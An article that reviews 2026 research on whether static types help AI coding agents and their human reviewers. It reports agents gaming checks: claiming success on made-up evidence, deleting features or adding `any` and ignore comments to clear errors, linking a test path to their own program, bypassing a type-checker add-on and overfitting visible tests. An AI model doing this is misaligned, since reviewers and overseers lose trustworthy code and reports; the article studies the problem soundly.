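Mündler and colleagues also reported that 94% of the compilation errors in their models' TypeScript were type errors and the other 6% were syntax errors. The 94% figure is now one of the best known in the argument for typed languages. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* cites it correctly but then asks readers to imagine their projects "if 94% of your failures went away", although the figure covers only compilation errors.

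The tone is playful, since the article also promises clearer skin, but the second sentence changes what the number means. The number is a share of compilation errors, and most of the models' failures were not compilation errors. The paper's tables imply that about 1,620 of the 3,816 programs the six models wrote from scratch for HumanEval, without constraints, failed. Only 292 of those, or 18%, failed because they didn't compile. On MBPP the share was 27%. The other failing programs compiled but didn't pass their tests.

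The same tables show that removing most of the compilation errors with type constraints reduced the total number of failing programs by between 4% and 5%. Some of the programs that now compiled still gave wrong answers, and others never finished.

Some type errors don't reflect a fault in the program's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the TypeScript compiler treats an empty list as permanently empty, so it rejects code that adds items to it. Mündler and colleagues describe this as a known limitation of the compiler. The fix was an extra annotation that tells the compiler more about the list without changing what the code does.

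Type errors made up roughly 16% of the failures on HumanEval and 25% on MBPP. These shares are much closer to the 15% of public JavaScript bugs that Gao, Bird and Barr found type checkers could detect than to 94%. The exercises are short and the models are old, so the shares will differ elsewhere. Neither these shares nor the 94% figure measures how many faults a type checker would prevent in a large project.

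### What the error message contains

When a model fixes its own type errors, the amount of detail in the checker's error messages matters. Compiler writers have kept these messages short because people skim long ones. A model can read several pages, and *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026) tests whether longer messages help it fix errors.

The researchers used Shplait, a teaching language that works out types without annotations and can also run programs with the type checker turned off. They took ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines, such as a search tree and a shortest-path calculation, and made six faulty versions of each, with exactly one type error in each version. In one, a function that should join two lists instead adds the first list to the second as a single item.

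An agent then tried to repair each of the 60 programs with each of four kinds of feedback separately. The first was only the failing tests. The second was the two types that conflicted, such as "Int vs. Listof(Int)", usually without a location. The third added the place where the checker detected the conflict, which can be far from the mistake in a language that infers types. That place was the line with the mistake in 39 of the 60 programs. The fourth added the other expressions the checker was processing when it detected the conflict. With all three kinds of type feedback, the agent also saw the test results once its code type-checked.

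The main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters, and repeated every combination ten times, for 2,400 trials. Krishnamurthi and Flatt then ran the same number of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, and again after replacing every name in the programs with a meaningless one. The table shows the share of trials in which the repaired program passed all its tests.

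| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Full type error | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

When the small model succeeded, it usually did so on its first edit. More detail therefore seems to have helped it guess the cause correctly rather than improve over several attempts. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that a type error points to a cause, while a failed test shows a symptom from which the model has to work backwards. They also note that the comparison can't separate the effect of the type system from that of a different kind of message.

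More detail didn't help with every program. With the faulty list function, the small model succeeded in all ten trials when it had the location and in only two when it had the full error. By contrast, when GPT-5.4-mini wrote mathematical models for optimisation problems in *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026), giving it only the location of a syntax error had a negligible effect, while giving it the full message markedly improved its results.

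Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve on programs this short and familiar, and it gained three percentage points from full type errors. It is one of Anthropic's cheaper models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably gain even less on the same programs. The gain rose to seven points when the names were meaningless, although the conflicting types alone were then worse feedback than failing tests.

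Krishnamurthi and Flatt also tested the saying among programmers in typed languages that code that type-checks probably works. The agent's final program type-checked in 872 trials and passed every test in 854 of those (97.9%). They warn that the high rate may reflect how they built the programs. Each was correct apart from a single type error, so undoing that error usually restored a working program. The agent could also use failing tests to correct a repair that type-checked but didn't work.

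New code can contain any number of mistakes, and many of them, like the faulty comparison in the refund function, produce no type error to send back to the model. For a reviewer, 97.9% is therefore not the chance that new code works if it type-checks.

### When the error reaches the model

Short exercises don't show whether type errors help an agent in a large existing codebase. *Talk* (2026), by the team behind the Python type checker Pyrefly, describes two experiments on this question. In each, agents attempted programming tasks with and without a type checker, and tests showed whether they succeeded.

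One set of tasks came from Meta's own code, which is mostly well typed. On those tasks, type checking raised the success rate from about 80% to 84%, and agents generally finished faster and in fewer steps. The other set was SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of tasks from popular Python projects, many of which are old and have few type annotations. Type checking made no meaningful difference to success on that set. The checker reported errors unrelated to the task, and agents turned to fixing imports and mismatched signatures in nearby code.

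That kind of distraction can create more work for reviewers. The change may still not do what the person asked for, and the diff now includes unrelated edits that somebody has to read.

The team attributes the different results to how well typed the code was. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks, checkers and models, so they don't isolate that cause. The team lists repeating the work on well-typed public code among its open questions.

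Checking after every edit worked best. When the checker ran only once, at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything. With frequent checks, models received errors while they were still working on the relevant code. Messages reporting no errors were useful too, because without them models tended to recheck the same things after every edit.

Models also responded better when the errors arrived as a separate message than when the tool attached them to its confirmation of an edit. Claude fixed almost any error it was shown, including irrelevant ones. GPT Codex, OpenAI's coding model, concentrated on the task and tended to ignore type errors unless the surrounding software made it address them. The Pyrefly team expects these habits to change with newer models.

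In his PyCon DE talk, Into recommends marking all existing type errors as ignored when a project first adopts the checker, so that an agent sees only the errors it has caused. The tool from Nous Research also reports only the errors that an edit introduced, but it attaches them to the edit's result, which was the less effective place in Pyrefly's experiments. Into also describes hooks, commands that run automatically at a set point in the agent's work. They are more reliable than written instructions, which agents often don't follow. His example hook runs the checker when the agent is about to finish, and the Pyrefly results suggest adding another that runs it after each edit.

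Research on command-line agents also suggests that an error helps only if the agent responds to it. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones, but agents in the successful runs responded to them far more consistently, 92% of the time. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence. A reviewer should therefore get the type checker's result from the project's own automated run rather than the agent's summary.

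### Clearing an error without fixing it

An agent can also make an error message disappear without solving the problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured this with a commercial checker made by Wynter's own company. The checker enforces project rules rather than types, such as which parts of a program may depend on which, but it reports violations to an agent in much the same way as a type checker does. Three Claude models worked on 25 pull requests with planted violations, five times each. With the checker's reports, the share of runs that ended in a real repair rose from 26% to 69% for the smallest model and from 45% to 93% for the largest. A real repair had to compile and keep the feature the pull request was meant to add.

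In other runs, the agent removed the violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added, which also removed the feature. The checker normally warns the agent about deleted files. With that warning off, the three models removed features in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs, compared with 7, 2 and 0 with it on. Anyone who counted only the remaining violations would have recorded all of these runs as successes.

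An agent can get rid of a type error even more easily, by adding a type escape such as `any` or an ignore comment. The reviewer then receives a change that passes the type checker but still contains the original mistake. Searching the diff for new escapes and deleted files is quick, and a project can automate it.

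## Typed and untyped languages compared on coding agents

If type errors help an agent correct its code, agents might do better work in statically typed languages. In 2026 several programmers and research groups tested this by giving agents similar tasks in different languages. Agents mostly succeeded about as often in dynamic languages as in static ones, and sometimes finished sooner and at lower cost. None of the tests recorded how long a person needed to review the results.

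### A small version of Git

*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Endoh, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a much simplified version of Git, the program most programmers use to store successive versions of their files. The agent received a specification and a set of tests, started from an empty directory and implemented four commands, then added four more in a second phase. Endoh repeated both phases 20 times in each of 15 setups, for a total of 600 runs. Thirteen of the setups were ordinary languages, and the other two were Python with the type checker mypy and Ruby with the type checker Steep.

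Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest, at 73–81 seconds and $0.36–0.39 for the two phases together. Endoh found the typed languages slower and more expensive by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, a range that matches the times for Go (102 seconds) and Ruby with Steep (187 seconds). Haskell was the slowest language with built-in static types, at 2.4 times Ruby's time.

The times for typed and untyped languages overlapped. Perl, Lua and Scheme, which are dynamic, all took longer than Go, Java and Rust. In the second phase, OCaml, which is statically typed, took 47 seconds and JavaScript took 45. Endoh suggests that starting from an empty directory favoured the top three languages, because the agent had to write only one file, while a Rust or TypeScript project also needs configuration files.

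Adding a type checker to Python and Ruby allows a fairer comparison, since the language stays the same. Full annotations and strict checking made Python about 1.7 times slower, and Steep made Ruby about 2.6 times slower. The finished programs were also about 39% longer, at 326 lines instead of 235 in Python and 304 instead of 219 in Ruby. A reviewer who reads every line therefore has more to read in the typed version, so types save that reviewer time only if they make it safe to skip some of the code.

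Dan Luu examined the benchmark in August 2026 and found that some of its tests didn't work. One failed because it looked for the finished program in a location where there was none. An agent working in Go got around this by linking that location to its own program. From then on, that test ran the Go program whichever language it was supposed to be testing.

Endoh had recorded only three failures in 600 runs, two in Rust and one in Haskell, and wondered whether unusual features of those languages had caused them. Luu found that both Rust failures came from the broken test, and that all the Rust programs passed when scored properly. In one of the failed runs, the agent had reported that "the tests are wrong", which may well have been correct, though Endoh took it for a hallucination.

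Two other tests passed regardless of the value they were meant to check. Agents could also read the tests, and many of the programs passed despite leaving out large parts of the specification. These faults affect the pass counts more than the times, although the times are less comparable if the programs differ in how much they implement.

Endoh helps develop Ruby and warns readers about that bias. Most of the programs had 200 to 400 lines, and he agrees with critics that static types might do better on a larger task. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* adds that the benchmark covered only speed and cost, not code quality or maintainability.

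### Two larger programs

Luu then compared languages on larger tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first task, the agents had to write a decoder for Zstd, a compression format, from its published standard. They had no internet access and couldn't see the tests. Luu ran each language at medium effort and at "ultra", which lets the agent work for much longer.

At medium effort, results were cheaper and more often correct in the better-known dynamic languages than in the static ones. At ultra effort that advantage disappeared, and a couple of static languages had the best results. The second task was to reimplement Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This time the agents could see one set of tests, and Luu scored them on another. Neither group of languages dominated on this task either. On both tasks, results tended to be cheaper and more often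 correct in more popular languages, though the correlation was not strong.

Luu wrote down beforehand, with 95% confidence, a prediction that the supposed advantage of dynamic languages wouldn't hold up, and it didn't. Luu also predicted, with 60% confidence, that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort. If forced to call that prediction right or wrong, Luu would call it wrong.

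A language's score could depend on a single quirk. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Zstd decoders in Clojure failed tests because they used a conversion that raises an error for any byte value above 127. These failures are weak evidence of how agents would do in Clojure on work that doesn't involve raw bytes. Luu also fixed more than 100 faults in the setup, expects that others remain, and has not published the code. Results from two tasks can refute a claim that one kind of language is always better, but they aren't enough to rank the languages.

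The tests also missed memory errors, such as reading past the end of stored data. A quick check of the Pandoc programs found such errors in every C version and all but one of the C++ versions. Rust's compiler rules out most of them in ordinary code, but anyone reviewing the C code would have to look for them or run a tool that does. Luu estimates that removing them from the C and C++ programs would have pushed the cost of those programs well above that of the Rust ones.

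Luu also tried a third task, a board game with ambiguous printed rules. Agents scored close to zero in every language.

### Bug reports and one Rails application

Nazarova (2026), in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*, studied repairs to existing software instead of new programs, using public benchmarks built from real issues in open-source projects in ten languages. On issues matched for difficulty, agents solved about 65% in both typed and dynamic languages. After her team corrected errors in the labels of three benchmarks that include both TypeScript and JavaScript, TypeScript fixes did no better than JavaScript fixes. Projects in different languages have different issues, so the first result depends on how well her team matched their difficulty.

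Her team also ran a more controlled experiment on one application built with Ruby on Rails, a framework for writing websites. Agents worked on it in plain Ruby, in Ruby with Sorbet (a type checker), and in Ruby with RBS (a notation for type signatures). Over 104 runs, the agents solved 57% to 61% of the tasks with type tools and 58% without. They used the type tools as instructed, which took up 20% to 28% of their time.

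This rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one. If the runs were split evenly, each version had about 35 runs, and the margin of error on the difference between any two versions is about 23 percentage points. The Pyrefly team saw type checking raise success by about four points on Meta's own code. Detecting a gain of that size here would take more than 2,000 runs of each version.

The figure in Nazarova's title is the share of their time that agents spent on type errors. One agent spent 13 minutes on a single browser check, longer than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in twelve Rails runs. But the figure includes only errors that appeared while the agent was working. It leaves out type errors in lines that never ran, which a reviewer or a user might still find.

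Nazarova runs Evil Martians, a software company that specialises in Rails. Evil Martians' *Rails Foundation* describes a coding-agent benchmark that the Rails Foundation commissioned from the company. Like Endoh, she therefore has a professional interest in the success of Ruby, a dynamic language. Her company has published every run and script so others can check the work.

### The cost in tokens

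*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) measured how much text agents produced to solve the same problem in Python and in three statically typed languages (Java, Rust and OCaml). Five models each attempted 100 programming contest problems in all four languages, for 2,000 runs. Agents had up to 40 steps and ten minutes per problem.

Some problems need far more work than others in any language, so the researchers separated the two effects with a statistical model:

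log(output tokens) = language effect + problem effect + error

Python is the baseline, with a language effect of zero. Raising e to the power of another language's effect gives the ratio of its token use to Python's on the same problem, so a ratio of 1.30 means 30% more tokens.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
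| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

All of these results differ from Python's by more than chance would explain, except Gemma's in Java and Rust. Accuracy was nearly the same in every language, except that Gemma's was much lower in OCaml.

The ratios describe a typical problem, and total token use can look different because a few very long runs dominate it. When Wu and colleagues divided all the tokens Claude Sonnet produced by the number of problems it solved, Python had the highest figure of the four languages, at about 6,100 tokens per solved problem, and Rust had the lowest, at about 4,500.

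Longer programs account for little of OCaml's extra token use. For the three open-weight models, the median OCaml solution was 272 tokens long against 190 in Python, but the median run produced 6,706 tokens against 2,548. Much of the difference came from repairing errors. Of Gemma's failed attempts in OCaml, 92% didn't compile. A type error is useful feedback only if the model knows the language well enough to act on it. On one problem, Gemma went through 14 rounds of type errors without changing its algorithm, sometimes resubmitting code it had already tried. Once it identified the error, the same algorithm passed every test.

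In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) found a much wider range of costs. They had Claude Code and Codex build 34 chess programs in 17 languages, including COBOL and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. A first working program in a mainstream language typically took a handful of prompts and cost $2 to $30. In the more unusual languages, it took 25 to 50 prompts and cost $60 to $480.

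### Why the effect of types is hard to isolate

| Comparison | Task and models | Runs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoh | Small version of Git; Claude Opus 4.6 | 600 | Typed setups 1.4–2.6 times slower | Tiny program, faulty tests |
| Luu | Zstd decoder and Pandoc; GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 Zstd decoders per language and setting | Neither group dominated; popular languages did somewhat better | Only two tasks, and a setup with many faults |
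| Nazarova, public benchmarks | Real issues in ten languages | Existing benchmark results | About 65% solved in both groups | Different issues in each language |
| Nazarova, Rails | One application, with and without type tools | 104 | 57–61% with, 58% without | Too few runs to detect a modest gain |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 contest problems; five models | 2,000 | OCaml used 28–69% more tokens than Python; accuracy nearly level | Short problems, tests supplied |
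| Acher and Jézéquel | Chess programs in 17 languages; Claude Code and Codex | 34 programs | Unusual languages cost far more | Few programs per language, no controls |

Languages differ in many ways besides their types, most obviously in how much code in each language the models were trained on. Companies don't publish those amounts, but Wu and colleagues point to a public collection of code that contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. This may be why every model used so many tokens in OCaml. Training data doesn't explain why four of the five models also used 18% to 34% more tokens in Java than in Python. Part of that difference is because Java programs are longer, and the comparison can't show how much of the rest is due to types.

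Comparing one language with and without a type checker avoids most of this problem, but training data still contains much more ordinary Python than fully annotated Python. Endoh suggests that Steep slowed the agent down more than mypy did because the model knew Steep less well.

Agents also sometimes use Python when they are assigned another language, so some results partly measure how well they work in Python. GPT-5.5 ran Python while working on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones, usually to try out an idea before translating it. On one OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet spent 23 steps in Python and then wrote an OCaml solution that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt.

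Task size matters because types are most useful when a change in one file can break code in another. A contest problem fits in one file that the agent has just written. Luu's tasks were much larger, but they also started with no existing code to break. The public benchmarks and the Rails application come closest to ordinary maintenance.

Thorough tests can also hide the value of types, because they catch many of the same mistakes. If two arguments are in the wrong order, a type checker may report it, but a good test will usually fail too. In the experiments by Endoh and by Wu and colleagues, the agents could run the same tests that decided their score. Wu and colleagues told their agents, "These are the only tests I care about." Luu objects that instructions like this produce brittle code. Before Luu told the agents about the hidden tests for Pandoc, several passed every visible test with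 programs that were useless for anything else. Telling them about the hidden tests lowered their scores on the visible tests and raised them on the hidden ones.

Finally, types can't help an agent that never runs the type checker. An agent can't run a Rust or Java program until the compiler has accepted it, but many tools run TypeScript by discarding the types. Nazarova found that agents ran the TypeScript compiler in only one TypeScript run out of ten. When her team installed an add-on that supplies type errors to Claude Code, the agents made their edits in ways that bypassed it. *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) had already noted that most coding agents had no access to this kind of tool. The tie between TypeScript and JavaScript therefore mostly reflects agents that could see type annotations but didn't check them.

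### What equal success rates leave open

Suppose an agent solves 65 of 100 tasks in TypeScript and 65 of 100 in JavaScript. The researchers use hidden tests to tell which solutions are correct. In either language, a reviewer without those tests receives 100 changes, 35 of which are wrong.

Types might let the reviewer accept the 65 good changes sooner, because some questions can be answered from the signatures without reading the function bodies. They might also make some of the 35 bad changes easier to spot. Or the reviewer might read every line anyway, and take longer because the typed version has more lines. The success rate is 65% in every case, so we can't tell from it whether types save the reviewer time.

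It also treats all failures alike, although a wrong change that compiles is much harder for a reviewer to catch than one that doesn't.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a measure slightly closer to a reviewer's workload, the share of commits in one company's project that fixed earlier mistakes. Each fix is another change that somebody may have to review. With Claude Opus, fixes made up 48.4% of the mainly Python commits and 41.7% of the mainly TypeScript ones. After a switch to a weaker model, the shares were 86.8% and 63.3%. The paper attributes the lower TypeScript shares to the compiler catching some mistakes before the agent committed them. But neither difference between the languages was statistically significant, and the two were probably used for different jobs in the project.

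### An experiment on review itself

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI-written changes with and without types and measured both their reading time and the faults they missed. The eye-tracking study by Flint and colleagues comes closest, but its participants were not deciding whether to accept a change.

Researchers have already measured review time in other experiments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several, including one in which 18 students did 36 reviews with or without a tool that splits a mixed change into separate parts. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a larger randomised trial at a company, which recorded how long reviewers spent on each change. That time rose by 5.5% when the review tool displayed AI-generated fixes, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The increase disappeared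 when the tool hid the fixes unless a reviewer opened them. Type annotations could also increase review time if reviewers feel they have to check them.

An experiment on types could take AI-written changes to a real codebase and prepare three versions of each that behave identically: one with no types, one with only basic types such as "number", and one with precise types such as the `RefundAmount` and `CapturedPayment` in the refund example. Each reviewer would see only one version of a given change, chosen at random. The experiment would need many different changes, because Flint and colleagues found that people's accuracy depended more on the program than on whether it had annotations.

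Some of the changes would contain a planted fault and the rest would be sound, so that rejecting every change would not count as success. The faults should include several that no type checker reports, like the refund function's faulty comparison. Others should be in the type itself, such as a `RefundAmount` that accepts zero, because an agent will often write the types as well as the code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) notes that little is known about how well developers judge machine-written specifications.

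The reviewers should be professionals who know the codebase. They would need to know that the type checker had passed and be free to choose what to read, since types can't reduce reading if reviewers must read everything. The researchers would record how many minutes each person spent reading, which files they opened, whether they accepted the change and how confident they were. The researchers would have to report time and missed faults together, because a faster review may have missed more faults. A repair task a week later would show whether people who had read less also understood less.

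The statistical model that Wu and colleagues used for tokens would also work for minutes, with an added effect for each reviewer. To detect a fall in missed faults from 40% to 30% by the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 350 reviews of faulty changes in each version, which is manageable. About 90 reviewers, each reading 12 faulty changes, would be enough, though differences between reviewers could mean that more reviews are needed.

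This design measures only how types affect the reader, because the code is the same in every version. Type checking also removes some errors before review. To measure that effect too, a second part could have agents carry out the same requests with and without a type checker, then give reviewers the code the agents produced.

A company could also run a longer trial on its everyday work, but it would have to measure reading time directly. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that the features of a change explain only a modest part of how many comments it gets or how long it takes to merge. Both seem to depend heavily on when reviewers are free and how the team works.

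To measure missed faults, the company could adapt a method from He and colleagues, who counted how often a change's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This was 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, which suggests that those authors were mostly busier. After a further adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. The researchers call the result only suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix was related to the earlier change. The company could look for that link in its own trial by recording which lines each fix replaced.

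## What still has to be read when the code type-checks

Code that passes a type checker has no type errors, but it can still contain every other kind of fault. One is wrong logic, like the refund function's faulty comparison, which ignores earlier refunds:

```typescript
if (cents > this.paid) return "exceeds payment";
```

A property-based test could find this fault if somebody had stated that total refunds must not exceed the payment. Otherwise a reviewer has to notice it by reading the code.

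Code that type-checks can also crash. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 errors in programs that seven models, mostly small or old, wrote for programming contests in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of those programs, 52,669 didn't compile. The other 34,057 compiled but failed while running, including 11,038 in Rust, whose compiler is the strictest of the four. The study left out programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, because classifying those requires knowing what the program was meant to do. Its figures therefore don't show how often faults like the one in the refund function occur.

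Other faults get through because the type checker never checked the code that contains them, or because the types were too vague to rule them out.

### How type escapes work

TypeScript's broadest type escape is `any`, a type that is compatible with almost everything. Suppose an agent writes code to pay a refund that a customer has requested on a web form:

```typescript
payment.refund(request.amount);         // rejected: a number is not a RefundAmount
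payment.refund(request.amount as any);  // accepted
```

The right fix is to call `RefundAmount.parse` and decide what to do if it returns `null`. The second line only removes the error message. The program will crash the first time a customer asks for a refund, because a plain number has no `inCents` function.

Other escapes cause no crash. The word `as` changes what the checker assumes about a value, but not the value itself. If an agent writes `id as CustomerId` when `id` is really an order number, the program continues with the wrong customer. An exclamation mark after a value makes the checker assume it isn't missing, and the comments `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-expect-error` suppress any error on the next line.

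An `any` can also spread. If a function returns `any`, the checker accepts whatever its callers do with the result, even in files where `any` never appears.

Python has similar escapes: the type `Any`, the function `cast` and the comment `# type: ignore`. By default, the type checker mypy also skips the body of any function without annotations, so an agent can avoid type errors by omitting the annotations, which leaves no mark in the code.

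Rust has no equivalent of `any`. Its main escape is the `unsafe` block, which is easy to find because, as *KaPilot* (2026) points out, the keyword is compulsory. But an agent can also write careless code that compiles without `unsafe`. Calling `unwrap` on a `Result` normally stops the program if there was an error. Converting a number with `as u8` turns 300 into 44 without warning, because a `u8` holds only 0 to 255.

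An escape is often a one-word edit, while a proper fix may require changing several files. If a company trains a model by rewarding clean builds without distinguishing escapes from proper fixes, training will favour whichever produces a clean build more reliably. This is a reason to expect escapes in agents' code, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

Some escapes are justified. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When the agents can't fix a type error without changing what the program does, they suppress it with `@ts-expect-error`. If the error is a real bug, they mark it for a person to review, and if the code works but doesn't fit the type system, they add an explanation. A reviewer can go straight to these comments.

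### Escapes in agents' pull requests

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript projects. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, nine times the average of 0.24 for people. Agents also used more casts and exclamation marks. Cursor added 2.46 `any`s for every one it removed and OpenAI Codex added 2.34, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

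These counts are per pull request, so longer changes by agents could explain part of the difference. The agents also used a wider range of type features, averaging 5.5 to 6.7 different ones per pull request against 2.7 for people. The data comes from 2025, and newer agents may behave differently. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for Python or Rust.

The paper also reports that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the people's, and suggests that projects may be accumulating type problems unintentionally. These acceptance rates are not evidence that reviewers let escapes through, because about 72% of the people's pull requests were still undecided, compared with 12% of the agents'. Among those with a decision, projects accepted about 91% of the people's and 52% of the agents'.

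It is also unclear how much harm an `any` does. Bogner and Merkel found one for every 100 lines in the average TypeScript application in 2022, before coding agents were in use. Applications with more of them had slightly more signs of poor design, and their bugs took slightly longer to fix, but bug fixes did not make up a larger share of their commits. Some escapes do cause bugs. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026) sorts 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects by kind and gives `as any` as an example of one kind.

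### Controlling escapes

Strict settings are the simplest remedy. TypeScript's strict mode turns on null checks and requires an annotation in many places where the compiler would otherwise assume `any`. Mypy's strict mode requires annotations on every function, whereas by default mypy silently skips the bodies of functions that have none. Both modes still allow a programmer or an agent to write `any` or `cast` explicitly.

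For that, projects use a linter, a program that searches code for forbidden patterns, and make the automated build fail when it finds one. In Rust, the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks in a project's own code. The tool cargo-geiger, which *Crustify* (2026) cites, also looks for unsafe code in the libraries the project uses. An older project usually can't ban every escape at once. At one `any` per 100 lines, a project of 100,000 lines has about a thousand, so it makes more sense to record the existing ones and reject only new ones.

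An agent can switch off a lint rule with yet another comment, or edit the file that lists the rules. Projects should therefore require a person's approval for changes to that file and count the comments as escapes too. A ban can also lead an agent to an escape that is harder to find. TypeScript accepts this function:

```typescript
function isOrder(value: unknown): value is Order {
  return true;
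}
```

Because the function's return type is `value is Order`, the checker treats the value as an order wherever the function returns true. But it doesn't verify that the function has examined the value, and the code has no `any`, cast or comment for a linter to find.

Simple counts have a similar weakness. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) describes a tool that agents run after their edits to count how often the word `unsafe` appears in each file. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but a one-line block counts the same as a thousand-line block, so an agent could lower the count by merging blocks.

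A reviewer who reads only the escapes added in a diff and the code that uses their values will miss new code that depends on an old `any` in another file. Some lint rules find these cases by following values of type `any` through the program.

### Unchecked data and plain strings

Programs receive data from web forms, databases and other companies' services, and a type annotation doesn't check any of it. For example, this code reads an order that another system has sent as text:

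```typescript
const order: { paid: number; refunded: number } = JSON.parse(text);
const total = order.refunded + 60;
```

The built-in function `JSON.parse` returns `any`, so the checker accepts whatever type the programmer declares for the result. If the other system sends the earlier refunds as `"40"`, then `refunded` is a string. JavaScript joins the two values instead of adding them, and the total becomes `"4060"` instead of 100. A search for escapes finds nothing in these two lines.

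The remedy is to check the data when it enters the program. If the programmer declares the result as `unknown`, TypeScript rejects code that uses it as an order without first checking its contents. Many projects use a library to compare incoming data with a description of its expected form. A reviewer then has to read the code where data enters the program, and can rely on the types everywhere else.

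Vague types leave a different gap. Suppose the program stores an order's state as a plain string instead of the union of five states:

```typescript
if (order.state === "canceled") restock(order);
```

The rest of the program spells the word "cancelled", so the condition is never true and the goods from cancelled orders never return to stock. The checker accepts the comparison because both sides are strings. With the union, it would report that the two values can never be equal. A reviewer should therefore look at the types an agent has chosen before relying on them.

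### Security flaws and TypePilot

Plain strings are also behind many security flaws. This line sends a customer an invoice:

```typescript
return readFile("invoices/" + request.query.name);
```

Code that type-checks can still allow path traversal and injection attacks. In path traversal, a customer who asks for `../passwords.txt` receives a file from outside the invoices folder, because the two dots mean "the folder above". In an injection attack, the attacker's text ends up inside a web page or a system command, where it runs as code.

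Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by coding agents. A few weaknesses kept recurring, including injection and path traversal, and projects merged many of the flawed changes.

*TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) tested whether types could prevent such flaws in Scala, a statically typed language. Its system calls a model once to write the program, again to list its vulnerabilities, and a third time to rewrite the program to remove them with the help of Scala's types. For a function that averages people's ages, one model created an `Age` type that accepts only values from 0 to 120, much like `RefundAmount`.

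The researchers compared this with a plain request for the program and with a single request that asked for safe code and recommended using types. They gave three open-weight models four tasks that needed input checks and five that were open to injection, then judged the programs by hand. Adding up their results for the three models gives these totals:

| Result | Plain request | Request for safe code | TypePilot |
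|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed on ordinary and invalid input, out of 45 | 19 | 23 | 35 |
| Programs fully safe from injection, out of 15 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

The improvement against injection is large, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of it is due to types, because TypePilot also had a separate step to find the vulnerabilities. Once it had a list of them, a model might have fixed many without types. One of the programs rated safe from injection failed the check that it compiled and worked. The tasks were tiny and the models are old, so the totals are weak evidence about current agents on real projects.

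Sternfeld and colleagues also asked models for programs in Stainless, a system for proving that Scala code is correct. None could consistently write code that compiled, and in one case a model avoided the proof by adding an annotation.

The shop could protect its invoices with a type like `Age`. If its file-reading function accepted only an `InvoiceName`, and that type's constructor rejected dots and slashes, nobody would have to look for path traversal in each piece of code that reads an invoice. Someone would still have to check that customers can open only their own invoices, because the code may type-check even if the agent forgot that rule.

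### What people change before merging

Some code works, type-checks and still doesn't belong in the project. Suppose the shop has a function `formatMoney` that every page uses to display prices, and an agent writes this instead:

```typescript
const label = "€" + (cents / 100).toFixed(2);
```

The label is correct for now, but if the shop starts selling in Swiss francs, somebody will update `formatMoney` and this page will still display euros.

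Studies of what people change in agents' pull requests give some idea of how common such problems are. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in public projects between February and April 2025. The projects merged 475 of them, and 214 of those (45.1%) received at least one further commit before the merge.

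The researchers read those commits and found bug fixes in 102 of the 214 revised pull requests (47.7%), or about a fifth of all merged pull requests. Many of the fixes made the code handle errors more strictly. One made the program stop after a failed file operation, where the agent's code had only issued a warning. A type checker would normally accept either version. People also updated documentation in 29.0% of the revised pull requests, reorganised code in 27.1% and corrected its style in 23.4%.

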